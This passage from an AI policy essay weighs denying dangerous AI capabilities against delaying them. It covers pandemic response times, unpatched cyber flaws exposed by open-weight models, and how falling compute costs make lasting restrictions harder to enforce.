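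Standards work best on organizations that want to do business openly, such as airlines, which need permission to land. A terrorist can use a downloaded model without a certificate, so standards bodies are a better template for preventing accidents and careless releases than for stopping deliberate misuse. They could still contribute to resilience by setting minimum security requirements for hospitals and water plants, or screening rules for companies that sell DNA.

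### What advocates of denial can reply

Hendrycks and colleagues' case for denial is strongest where defense may come too late, as with an engineered pandemic. Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorizations, and an international goal is to cut that to 100 days. If an outbreak of 100 cases doubled every week unchecked, it would reach about 1.6 million cases (100 × 2¹⁴) in 14 weeks, or 98 days. Masks, ventilation and broad antivirals could help before a vaccine was ready, but only if governments had prepared them. The risk of a late defense is a good reason to delay biological abilities for longer than hacking abilities, but it does not make permanent denial more feasible, because better algorithms and open releases erode the controls in both fields.

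Another objection is that copying is much faster than repair, and Glasswing's record supports it. A file of weights can cross the world in minutes, while thousands of reported flaws went unpatched for months. In August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Brockman's company competes with those models, but the backlog supports his warning. A longer delay would have helped, but Chinese developers ended the buffer, so Washington could not have extended it alone. Z.ai's two weeks also did little to help, because at their summer and autumn pace, open-source maintainers would have patched only about 45 of Anthropic's findings in that time.

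Advocates of denial can also argue that delay requires the same tools as denial. Someone has to guard unpublished weights, check who is using a model and persuade developers not to publish too soon. Toner largely concedes this. Delay still requires controlling fewer organizations than lasting denial does. Suppose an ability first takes 10²⁶ operations to train, and better algorithms cut that number to a third each year. After one year, reproducing the ability within twelve months still takes about 2,600 H100s. After five years, it takes about 33. A government seeking a one-year delay can therefore concentrate on large developers, but lasting denial would eventually require it to watch small companies and university laboratories.

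A delay can turn into denial if officials keep renewing it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect governments to demand more control as AI abilities advance, and ask advocates of restriction to say in advance where they would stop. For a delay, that would mean setting an end date when the restriction begins and listing the repairs defenders should complete by then.
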